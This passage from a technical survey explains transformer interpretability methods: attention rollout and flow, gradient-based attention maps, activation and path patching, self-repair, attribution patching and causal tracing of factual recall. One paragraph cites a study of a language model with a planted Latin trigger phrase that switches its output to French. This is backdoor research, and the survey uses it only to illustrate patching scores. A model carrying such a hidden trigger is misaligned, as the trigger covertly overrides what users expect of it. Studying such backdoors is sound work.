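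One could instead compute a single maximum flow to all the input tokens together and record how much each receives. But Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) show in *Generalized Attention Flow* that these amounts need not be unique. In the two-token example, "Space" can receive anything from 0.25 to 0.35 while the total stays at its maximum of 1. They add a penalty term to the problem so that it has only one solution.

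### The test on verb number

Abnar and Zuidema tested their methods on a six-layer encoder that reads a sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb should be singular or plural. Given "the key to the cabinets", the model should rely on "key", not "cabinets". Its predictions were correct 96 percent of the time.

They replaced each token in turn with a marker for an unknown word and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then correlated these removal scores with the attention scores of the classification token, which the model uses to produce its answer. The table gives the average rank correlation over 2,000 sentences.

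| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, both methods score much higher than raw attention. The gap is smaller when gradients are the reference, with raw attention at 0.46, rollout at 0.54 and flow at 0.61.

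But raw attention in layer 1 does almost as well as rollout in layer 6, without any tracing. The correlation is also sensitive to detail. In layer 1, rollout differs from raw attention only by the residual term, which halves every weight and adds 0.5 to the classification token's score for itself. Halving doesn't change the order of the other tokens, so the drop in correlation from 0.69 for raw attention to 0.32 for rollout should come entirely from the change in that token's rank.

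The correlations were much weaker for a sentiment classifier, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) trained further on film reviews. Over 100 sentences, the last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, all too low to be much use for explaining a prediction. The verb task may have been unusually easy, since a single noun usually decides the answer.

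### What the graph leaves out

The graph captures only the model's attention weights. It omits the value vectors, so a large weight on a short vector, as at BERT's separator token, counts as much as the same weight on a long one. It also omits the MLP layers, which can transform or cancel the information that attention brings in.

Averaging over heads loses more information. If one head of eight puts all its weight on "Needle" while the other seven are idle and attend only to the first token, the average weight on "Needle" is 0.125, however important that head is. Abnar and Zuidema also describe a version for a single head, but it still averages over the heads in all the layers below.

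Rollout's even split between attention and the residual stream is also a poor estimate. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) extended the group's earlier work on vector lengths to include the residual connection and the normalising step. In BERT-base, other positions contributed an average of 18.8 percent to a position's new vector, whereas rollout's formula implies 48.6 percent. The figure ranged from 1.3 to 61.3 percent across tokens and layers, so no fixed split would be accurate for all of them.

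This result need not contradict the finding that a token accounts for less than a third of its own vector after one layer, because the two measures treat context differently. The gradient measure adds up the sizes of the other tokens' separate contributions, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues add the vectors before measuring their combined size, so the contributions can cancel. The gradient measure also includes the MLP layer.

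Finally, rollout does not show whether a token counts for or against a prediction. In a film review, "tedious" may count against the label "positive" and "moving" in its favour, but both can get high scores. Rollout also does not depend on which label is being explained, so for a picture of a cat and a dog, it gives the same map for "cat" and "dog".

### Why early tokens win in decoders

Abnar and Zuidema tested only encoders, and they warned that both methods would favour early tokens in a decoder. The first position in a decoder can attend only to itself, so it keeps any share that reaches it, while every other position passes some of its share further back at each layer. If the second position always splits its attention equally between itself and the first, then with the residual term it keeps 0.75 of its share per layer. After 12 layers it has 0.75¹², or about 3 percent, and the first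 position has the other 97 percent, although no layer gave the first more attention than the second.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for attention without the residual term. If the model's weight matrices stay within certain bounds, the product converges on the first token as depth increases, regardless of the text. Attention sinks at the first token can speed up this convergence but can't slow it.

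*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in real models. It used gradients to measure how strongly each input position affects the predicted next token in ten decoder models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. Influence was often highest at both ends of the text. The paper then compared this profile with three versions of rollout by calculating how far the scores would have to move on average to match it, as a fraction of the text's length. This distance was 0.62 without the residual term, 0.60 with the residual term at its usual weight of one half, and 0.09 when the paper measured attention's share in each layer instead of assuming it.

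That is good evidence that the fixed half causes much of the bias. It does not show that the corrected version picks out the right words in a given text, because Herasimchyk and colleagues compared average profiles by position and deliberately removed much of the text's content from the attention patterns.

### Adding gradients

The best-known successors to rollout keep the product of matrices and change what goes into them. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, choose an answer, such as "cat", and compute the gradient of its score with respect to every attention weight. They multiply each gradient by a relevance value from layer-wise relevance propagation, set negative products to zero, and average over heads. In a follow-up, Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder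 Transformers*, replaced the relevance values with the attention weights themselves. For ordinary self-attention, each layer's matrix is then

B = I + meanₕ (Gₕ ⊙ Wₕ)⁺

where Wₕ holds the weights of head h, Gₕ their gradients, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ⁺ sets negative numbers to zero.

This addresses several of the omissions. The map now depends on the answer and discards attention that counts against that answer. A head whose weights hardly affect the answer has small gradients, so it contributes little to the average. The gradient for a weight depends on the value vector and on everything the later layers do with it, so the calculation also includes the MLP layers, though only through their response to small changes.

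One can test such maps by masking the highest-scored parts of the input first and measuring how quickly the model's accuracy falls. Lower average accuracy under masking indicates a better map. On 50,000 ImageNet pictures, the average was 24.0 percent with raw last-layer attention, 20.1 with rollout, 17.0 with the first gradient method and 17.3 with the simpler formula. The first gradient method scored 18.0 when it used only the last layer, so most of the improvement came from the gradients and relevance values, and multiplying through the layers added about one point.

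Rollout did worse than raw attention in VisualBERT, a model that answers questions about images. When Chefer and colleagues removed words from the question, starting with the highest-scoring ones, average accuracy was 31.7 percent with the gradient method, 36.5 with raw attention and 40.8 with rollout. They left attention flow out of their tests because it was too slow.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht added gradients to attention flow by using the product of attention weight and gradient as the capacity. They masked the highest-scoring tokens in five text classification datasets and measured the drop in the predicted label's probability. On short film reviews, the average drop was 0.32 for rollout, 0.35 for raw attention, 0.37 for their version of flow without gradients and 0.43 for flow with gradients. Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets.

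### Recent evaluations

Despite these results, rollout is still commonly used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists it as one of two standard attribution methods for transformers, and *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) uses it with a gradient-weighted version to separate general attention patterns from class-specific ones.

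How well rollout performs depends on the model and the test. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods on Qwen3-VL-8B, which reasons in text about an image before it answers. When they removed image patches and prompt tokens in order of their score, rollout's ranking was the worst or second worst on five of six benchmarks. When they restored image patches alone, it was second best on two.

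The best method in that comparison was the paper's own. It also sums over all paths, but these run through the words of the model's reasoning, and each link measures how much a value vector contributes to the update at the receiving token. The method did much worse without the indirect paths. The likelihood of the model's response under removal then averaged 0.273 instead of 0.187 (lower is better). Tracing indirect paths can therefore be worthwhile if the links measure more than attention.

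Rollout's results on image classifiers are also mixed. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports a removal score, where lower is better, of 0.211 for rollout in a small image transformer, against 0.367 for last-layer attention and 0.480 for a random ranking. On a second dataset, rollout still beat last-layer attention but lost to RISE, a method that masks random parts of the image and needs no access to the model's internals. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) found that rollout's maps were stable but poor at locating the object. They could apply rollout to only one of seven image transformers, because the others lack the single global attention matrix it requires.

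Even accurate rollout scores would not be enough to locate a concept. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", rollout gives the final position one score for each word of the prompt. A high score for "Needle" would suggest that information from that position reached the final position. Like a single head's weights, the score would not show what the information was, in which layer the model retrieved the city, or along which direction the model encoded the city.

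## Activation patching and the choices that shape its results

Attention weights and rollout scores come from running a model without modifying it. In activation patching, a researcher replaces one activation during a run with an activation from the same model's run on a different input, then measures how the output changes. This tests whether the model uses the information at that location. The result depends a good deal on the choice of the other input.

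### The three runs

Patching works best with two prompts that have the same number of tokens and differ in one respect. A partner for "The Space Needle is in downtown" could be "The Willis Tower is in downtown", which a capable model continues with "Chicago". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the procedure into three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the Space Needle prompt, and the researcher saves its activations.
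2. In the corrupted run, it processes the Willis Tower prompt, and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, it processes the Willis Tower prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation, such as an MLP layer's output at "Tower", with the saved value from "Needle". All later layers compute as usual from the altered value.

The researcher then repeats the third run for every layer and position of interest.

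A common measure of the output is the logit difference, here the score for "Seattle" minus the score for "Chicago". Suppose it is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. Changing the whole prompt moves it by 6, which is the total effect. The patch alone moves it by 4.5, which is the indirect effect, or the part of the change that passes through the patched site. Their ratio is the recovery:

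recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75

A recovery of 0 means that the patch made no difference, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result. Recoveries at different sites need not add up to 1, because two sites on the same path can both have a recovery of 0.75. Recovery can also be negative. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model with a planted Latin phrase that switches its output from English to French. Most of its MLP layers had recoveries between −0.05 and −0.20. Kulumba and colleagues attribute these negative values to the mismatch between one clean activation and its corrupted surroundings, rather than to the layers suppressing French.

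The results also depend on which activations are overwritten. Patching the residual stream at a position brings in the results of all earlier layers at once. Patching it at the final position after the last layer always gives a recovery of 1, because that activation alone determines the next-token prediction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends starting with the residual stream, then patching single layers and heads, and only then testing the connections between them.

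### Restoring a clean activation or inserting a corrupted one

One can also patch in the opposite direction by inserting an activation from the Willis Tower run into the Space Needle run. Restoring a clean activation tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while inserting a corrupted one tests whether the clean activation was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda call these operations denoising and noising, even when no random noise is involved, and stress that the two are not symmetric.

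For example, suppose components A and B feed into component C, and only C affects the output. A and B both have the value 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt.

| | Restore clean A in the corrupted run | Insert corrupted A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | 1 AND 0 = 0, no effect | 0 AND 1 = 0, answer lost |
| C = A OR B | 1 OR 0 = 1, answer restored | 0 OR 1 = 1, no effect |

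The results for B are the same, while patching C has an effect every time. Someone who only restores activations will therefore miss both A and B in the AND case, and someone who only inserts corrupted ones will miss both in the OR case.

Heimersheim and Nanda also describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Inserting corrupted values at the head, the neuron or the embedding of either word breaks the answer. Restoring clean values one at a time works only at the neuron, because its clean value already reflects the clean values of everything before it. Restoring the head brings back "Nobel" but not "Peace". A high recovery may therefore mark a place where the model has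 already finished the relevant computation.

Real transformers contain both structures. A head that depends on an earlier head behaves like an AND, and redundant heads behave like an OR.

### Path patching and the indirect-object circuit

The best-known application of patching is a study of GPT-2 small, a decoder with 12 layers of 12 heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The model scored the right name above the subject's name in 99.3 percent of their sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

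Patching a head in the ordinary way changes the input to every later layer, so it cannot show whether the head affects the output itself or through other heads. Path patching limits the change to chosen connections:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the activations of both runs.
2. Choose a sending head and a receiver, for example the final logits.
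3. Run the original sentence again, but let the receiver get the sender's output from the three-name version. The change may travel through the residual stream and the MLP layers, but not through other attention heads.
4. Compute everything after the receiver as usual, and measure the logit difference.

With the logits as the receiver, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused a large drop (9.6 means layer 9, head 6, both counted from zero). Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 caused a large increase, so these heads normally work against the right answer.

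Wang and colleagues then found that, at the final token, the three helpful heads give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. Over 500 sentences, the more weight the heads gave a name, the more their output raised that name's score (a correlation above 0.81). To check whether the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would write if it attended only to a given name. The name was among the top five predictions more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. They called the three heads name movers. The intervention, the attention pattern and the copying test all point to the same heads and function.

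Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to names in much the same way as the name movers, but their outputs lower the name's score. Attention patterns alone would not have been enough to show that the two groups of heads have opposite effects.

To find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John", Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching with the name movers' queries as the receiver. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had the largest effects. These heads attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and replacing their contribution made the name movers attend more to the first "John". They depend on earlier heads that detect the repetition. Further experiments separated two signals that the four heads send, the repeated name itself and the position where it first occurred. Both matter, but the position has the larger effect, so the model seems to rule out "John" mostly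 by where the name first appeared.

The whole circuit has 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of all other heads with averages over three-name sentences, the circuit alone produced 87 percent of the original logit difference. If the model identifies the subject by detecting a repeated name, a second mention of "Mary" should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which GPT-2 scored the subject's name above "Mary" from 0.7 percent to 23 percent. An additional mention of the subject had no such effect.

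The circuit did less well on a harder test, which checks whether it contains everything the model uses for the task. If it does, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should reduce performance by about the same amount. The reductions were similar when the heads were chosen at random or were a whole group with one function. But a search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 apart, which is 87 percent of the original logit difference. The circuit is enough to perform the task on these sentences, but the model evidently has other ways of performing it.

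### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads had begun to write the name to the output. Wang and colleagues called the eight most influential of these heads "backup name movers". The result of the removal alone would make the original name movers seem almost irrelevant.

Wang and colleagues suspected that this compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it to occur.

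McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a component's importance. The direct effect is the change in the output when the component's activation is replaced and all other components keep their original values. The total effect is the change when later layers can respond to the replacement. (Both measure the effect of replacing a component, whereas the recovery score concerns the effect of changing the prompt.) On 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. This was unexpected because removing a useful component also deprives later layers of an input they may need, which should make the total effect at least as large. When they replaced the output of an attention layer in the middle of the network, later layers made up for about 70 percent of the loss.

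Part of the compensation came from later attention layers, which contributed more than before, and part came from late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the model's top answer and now lowered it less. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this second mechanism with a component that adds x to a score and a later one that subtracts 0.7x. If x is 1, the first component contributes 1 to the score, but removing it also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by just 0.3. Neither number is simply the component's true importance.

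Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the actual change in the right answer's logit minus the change in the component's direct effect. If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They measured self-repair for single heads in several model families on ordinary text. Many heads in the later layers showed it, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the head's original direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

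Some of this comes from normalisation. Before the model computes its output scores, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this offsets about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average. How often the divisor shrinks depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head mattered most, the divisor shrank in every case when they set the output to zero, and in 91 percent of cases when they used the head's output on other text. Replacing an activation with zeros is therefore the least trustworthy form of ablation in this respect.

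Self-repair may help explain why Michel and colleagues could remove most heads one at a time with so little damage. It is less of a problem for finding the few most important heads, because these usually matter so much more than the rest that even one that loses 70 percent of its apparent effect tends to stand out. The ranking of heads with middling effects is much less certain.

### Which prompt to compare with

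Zhang and Nanda tested whether a matched prompt about a different subject gives the same result as the random noise that Meng and colleagues used. Using 145 pairs of factual prompts with GPT-2 XL, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at the subject's last token and moved this window through the network. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible with matched prompts. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

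On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, matched prompts gave a more concentrated result than noise, so noise does not always exaggerate the peak. The indirect-object circuit offers a better clue to what goes wrong with noise. In clean sentences, the name movers gave the indirect object an average attention weight of 0.58. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", "John" became the right answer, and the heads attended to "John" as they had to "Mary" before. With noise on the second "John", the heads split their attention between "Mary" (0.26) and "John" (0.21).

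Restoring the four heads that steer the name movers fully recovered the logit difference with matched prompts (a recovery of 1.04) but recovered only about half of it with noise (0.49). The noise probably did more than remove the information about which name was repeated. It seems to have put the model into a state that ordinary text does not produce. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the amount of noise also matters, because with slightly less the model may still give the right answer.

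Matched prompts take more work. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) examines how models handle code with misleading comments or function names, using 45 short Python snippets written in three versions each. The researchers made sure that all four of their models split each change into the same number of tokens, so that every later token kept its position. Patching the residual stream showed effects at the changed words in the early layers, at a few intermediate tokens in the middle layers, and near the end of the prompt in the late layers.

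Patching between two matched prompts reveals only the components that handle what differs between them. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, comparing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" finds the components that handle the landmark, while comparing it with an Italian translation finds those that handle the language. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" could show where the model selects which fact to retrieve.

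Even within one task, activation patching can identify different components depending on how the prompt is changed. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the name movers when they corrupted the second mention of the subject's name, but almost every variant of the method found all three when they corrupted the first mention and the indirect object.

### Probability or logit difference

Probability is easy to understand, but the same change in a logit can shift it by very different amounts. If a component adds 2 to the logit of the right answer, the probability of that answer may rise from 0.1 to 0.7 percent or from 30 to 76 percent, depending on where it started. A patch can therefore appear to matter more just because other components had already made the answer fairly likely.

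Where Zhang and Nanda located factual recall depended on the metric they used. They divided the total effect of the MLP layers at the last subject token by the total effect at the middle subject tokens. With matched prompts, this ratio was 4.33 using probability and 1.22 using logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger share only when noise was combined with logit difference. The claim that facts are recalled at the last subject token therefore depends partly on the choice of metric.

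Probability can also miss components that lower the right answer's score. In the corrupted indirect-object sentences, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant below −0.027. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, so probability missed it, but logit difference detected it. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability before patching was 0.0005. Probability then missed both heads that lower the right name's score, while logit difference still detected them.

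Both papers prefer logit difference, but it can also mislead. Suppose the corrupted run gives "Seattle" a score of 10 and "Chicago" 12, and a patch simply damages the model, lowering both to 9. The difference rises from −2 to 0. If the difference in the clean run is 4, the recovery is 0.33, even though the score of "Seattle" fell. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two scores separately and comparing several metrics.

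### How many layers to patch together

Patching several neighbouring layers together gives a larger effect than patching one, and Meng and colleagues used such windows to map factual recall. Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching each layer separately and adding up the effects. With Meng and colleagues' original noise corruption and probability metric, the highest effect from patching layers together was 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Patching single layers produced only a weak peak at layer 15.

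The layers may do something together that none of them does alone, as in the AND case. Unlike a single patch, a window also keeps corrupted information from passing through the patched layers. Either way, the effect belongs to the whole window, so a bright cell at layer 15 in such a map does not mean that layer 15 produced it.

### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for every site and every pair of prompts. As an extreme example, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *AtP* that Chinchilla 70B, a language model from Google DeepMind, computes 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt, each a possible site to patch. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposed using gradients to estimate the effects of all the patches at once.

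Write the metric M as a function of the activation a at one site, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. Patching replaces a with a′, and the exact effect is M(a′) − M(a). If the change is small, the metric responds almost linearly:

M(a′) ≈ M(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

The estimated effect is therefore (a′ − a) · ∇M(a), the difference between the activations times the gradient of the metric. If the activation changes by (0.5, −1) and the gradient is (2, 0.5), the estimate is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The gradient comes from the run that would be patched, which is the clean run when corrupted activations are inserted. One backward pass gives the gradients for every activation, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect at every site. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, by Syed, Rager and Conmy, applies the same approximation to the connections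 between components and uses it to prune the least important ones.

Kramár and colleagues recommend using attribution patching to rank sites by their estimated effects, then patching the top ones exactly to remove false positives. But this misses sites whose estimates are far too low, and the researchers found two common causes of such underestimates.

The linear estimate can fail when attention is saturated. Suppose a head chooses between two positions whose keys have dot products of 6 and 0 with the query. The first position gets a weight of 0.998. If the corrupted key lowers its dot product to 0, the weight falls to 0.5. But the softmax is nearly flat at 6, with a slope of about 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the drop is 6 × 0.0025, or 0.015, which is less than a thirtieth of the true drop. Kramár and colleagues solve this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the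 gradient only for what comes after.

The other reason is cancellation. Suppose a component directly raises the metric by 1.00 and indirectly lowers it by 0.90, for a total effect of 0.10. If the approximation makes the indirect effect 10 percent too large, the estimate becomes 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. To detect such cases, they repeat the backward pass several times, each time blocking the gradient through a different layer, so the two effects no longer cancel in every estimate.

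Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of attribution patching's error to how the rest of the network responds to a patch, rather than to the patched unit's activation function. In three families of models, the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the activation function, and the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated (0.04). A correction based on the unit alone produced errors of more than 750 percent.

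They instead add the next term of the Taylor series for the whole network:

estimate = δ · ∇M + ½ δᵀHδ

where δ is the change a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. The matrix itself would be far too large to compute, but the calculation needs only the product Hδ, which takes one additional backward pass per component. If the change is large, one can divide it into several steps and calculate both terms at each. In the example of saturated attention, a single step would raise the estimated drop only from 0.015 to 0.059, still far below the true 0.5.

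The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, comparing numbers | 19.51 | 7.75 | 6.51 |
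| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 |

The correction works well for indirect objects in most models, though in Pythia-410M a single step overshot and more than doubled the error. It hardly helps for factual recall, where errors of around 50 percent remain, so anyone using gradients to find the components that recall a fact should confirm the results by exact patching.

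Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term to flag estimates that may be unreliable. They divide its size by that of the first-order estimate and flag components where the ratio exceeds 0.3. In GPT-2, a head that helps detect repeated names ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Its ratio was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th. In Pythia-410M, the threshold caught 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40 percent of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large.

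In a follow-up, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that many of attribution patching's errors on a single prompt have the same sign, and that a given component tends to be off in the same way on every prompt of a task. They therefore patched a small sample exactly and used its errors to correct the other estimates. On a single prompt in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the error by 17 to 26 percent compared with using the same computing time for exact patches alone. For a component's average effect over many factual prompts, it reduced the error of attribution patching by 75 to 79 percent. The latter result is encouraging because the second-order correction did worst on factual recall, although the two papers measured the error differently and mostly on different models.

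### What a patching result supports

If restoring the activation at "Needle" gives a recovery of 0.75, this supports the claim that some difference between the Space Needle and Willis Tower prompts passes through that site, at least for this patching direction and metric. It does not show whether the activation already contains the city or only identifies the landmark, with later layers looking up the city. One could test this by patching the same activation into "The Willis Tower opened in the year". If the answer changes to the year the Space Needle opened, the activation carries more than the name of a city.

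A negative result supports much less. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, concludes that if the output stays the same, the information "was encoded elsewhere". The AND case is a counterexample, because restoring A alone doesn't change the output even though A carries half of what C needs. A backup component can also hide an effect when one inserts a corrupted activation, and a metric such as probability can miss an effect.

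Activation patching also misses information that the two prompts share. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Both prompts call for a country, so a component that encodes this has the same value in both runs, and swapping it changes nothing, however much the model depends on it.

A null result therefore means only that replacing one activation with a particular value did not change the chosen metric. Patching in both directions and using several kinds of corrupted prompt can rule out some of the other explanations. Patching sites in groups would also reveal many AND and OR structures, but the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit have 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample of them.

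## Where facts are recalled, and whether editing confirms it

A model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" has to get the city from its weights, because the prompt doesn't mention it. Activation patching alone cannot show which weights these are. Meng and colleagues tried to identify them by tracing the recall of facts through the model's activations, then rewriting weights where the trace was strongest and checking whether the answers changed as expected.

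### Tracing 1,000 facts

The main tracing experiment used 1,000 factual statements and GPT-2 XL, a decoder with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. For each statement, Meng and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a spread three times that of the embeddings, and left the rest of the prompt intact. They then restored one clean residual-stream vector at a time and measured the total and indirect effects as differences in the probability of the correct answer.

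On average, the noise lowered the probability by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. This early site was the new discovery. The large effects at the prompt's last token in the late layers were expected, because the model computes its prediction from that position.

To find out what produces the effect at the early site, they restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers separately. At the subject's last token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP outputs and 1.6 points for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. These figures are for windows of neighbouring layers, and the size of the peak depends on the corruption and metric used.

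### Severing the MLP layers

Meng and colleagues added a control to test whether a restored state already contains the city or whether later MLP layers still have to supply it. They recorded the MLP outputs at the subject's last token in the noisy run. Then they restored a clean state as before, but held the MLP outputs at that token to the recorded values so the MLP layers could not respond to the restoration.

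Severing the MLP layers in this way removed the effect of states in the lowest layers, while states in higher layers mostly kept theirs. Severing the attention layers produced no such transition. The low-layer states evidently need the MLP layers above them, while the higher-layer states already contain most of what the MLP layers contribute. This is better evidence for a computation in the middle layers than the heatmap alone. The control is imperfect, however, because it also feeds in MLP outputs computed from the noisy name, which may counteract the restored state.

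From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed the localized factual association hypothesis, which holds that the middle MLP layers recall facts at the last token of the subject. Each of these layers takes a representation of the subject as input and outputs memorized properties of it. The outputs add up in the residual stream, and attention in the higher layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well, which matters for the editing experiments.

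### From the subject to the answer

Under the hypothesis, attention has a minor role, carrying information that the MLP layers have already retrieved. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examined that transfer in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. For each model, the study used about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly.

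Their method, attention knockout, blocks chosen connections between positions by setting the attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight zero. They stopped the last position from attending to the subject in a window of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2 XL, five in GPT-J) and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. In the middle-to-upper layers, it fell by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other words of the prompt, which express the relation ("is in downtown"), lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, and the critical layers were earlier.

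Geva and colleagues describe recall in three steps:

1. The early MLP layers enrich the vector at the subject's last token with many properties of the subject.
2. Information about the relation moves to the last position of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the right property from the enriched subject.

To test the first step, they multiplied the subject's vector by the model's output matrix to get a score for every word in the vocabulary. They then counted how many of the 50 top-scoring words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The share of related words rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero reduced this share by about 88 percent, compared with less than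 30 percent for attention layers. This shows that the early MLP layers supply words related to the subject, but not that they supply the particular property the prompt asks for. Reading vectors through the output matrix is also only an approximation, especially in early layers.

The evidence for the third step is that in 68.2 percent of prompts, at least one attention layer's update at the last position had the model's eventual answer as its top word, compared with 31.3 percent for MLP layers. The attention figure dropped to 30.2 percent when the last position could not attend to the subject. The attention heads also do more than pass on the subject's most prominent property, since the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector before a layer brought it to the top.

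Some factual knowledge also seems to be stored in the attention heads' weights. Geva and colleagues multiplied together the matrices that each head uses to turn an input token into an output, then checked whether the answer was among the ten words the head most strongly associates with a token of the subject. At least one head had the right association in 30.2 percent of the successful extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 percent in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, these associations were spread over 150 heads. The analysis is an approximation that feeds the heads raw token embeddings, but its results are a good reason to doubt that attention only copies what MLP layers have retrieved.

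Causal tracing finds states that can restore an answer, while attention knockout finds connections the model needs to pass information on. The same position can therefore matter in the early layers under causal tracing and in the upper layers under knockout. Knockout can also miss information from the subject that reached other positions before the blocked layers. Blocking a window of layers reduces this problem but does not remove it.

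### Several partial answers that add up

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that recall in Pythia-2.8b, a decoder with 2.8 billion parameters, is less orderly than the single lookup suggested by enrichment followed by extraction. Given "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", some components raise the scores of many things related to the Colosseum, others raise the scores of many countries, and both groups raise the score of "Italy".

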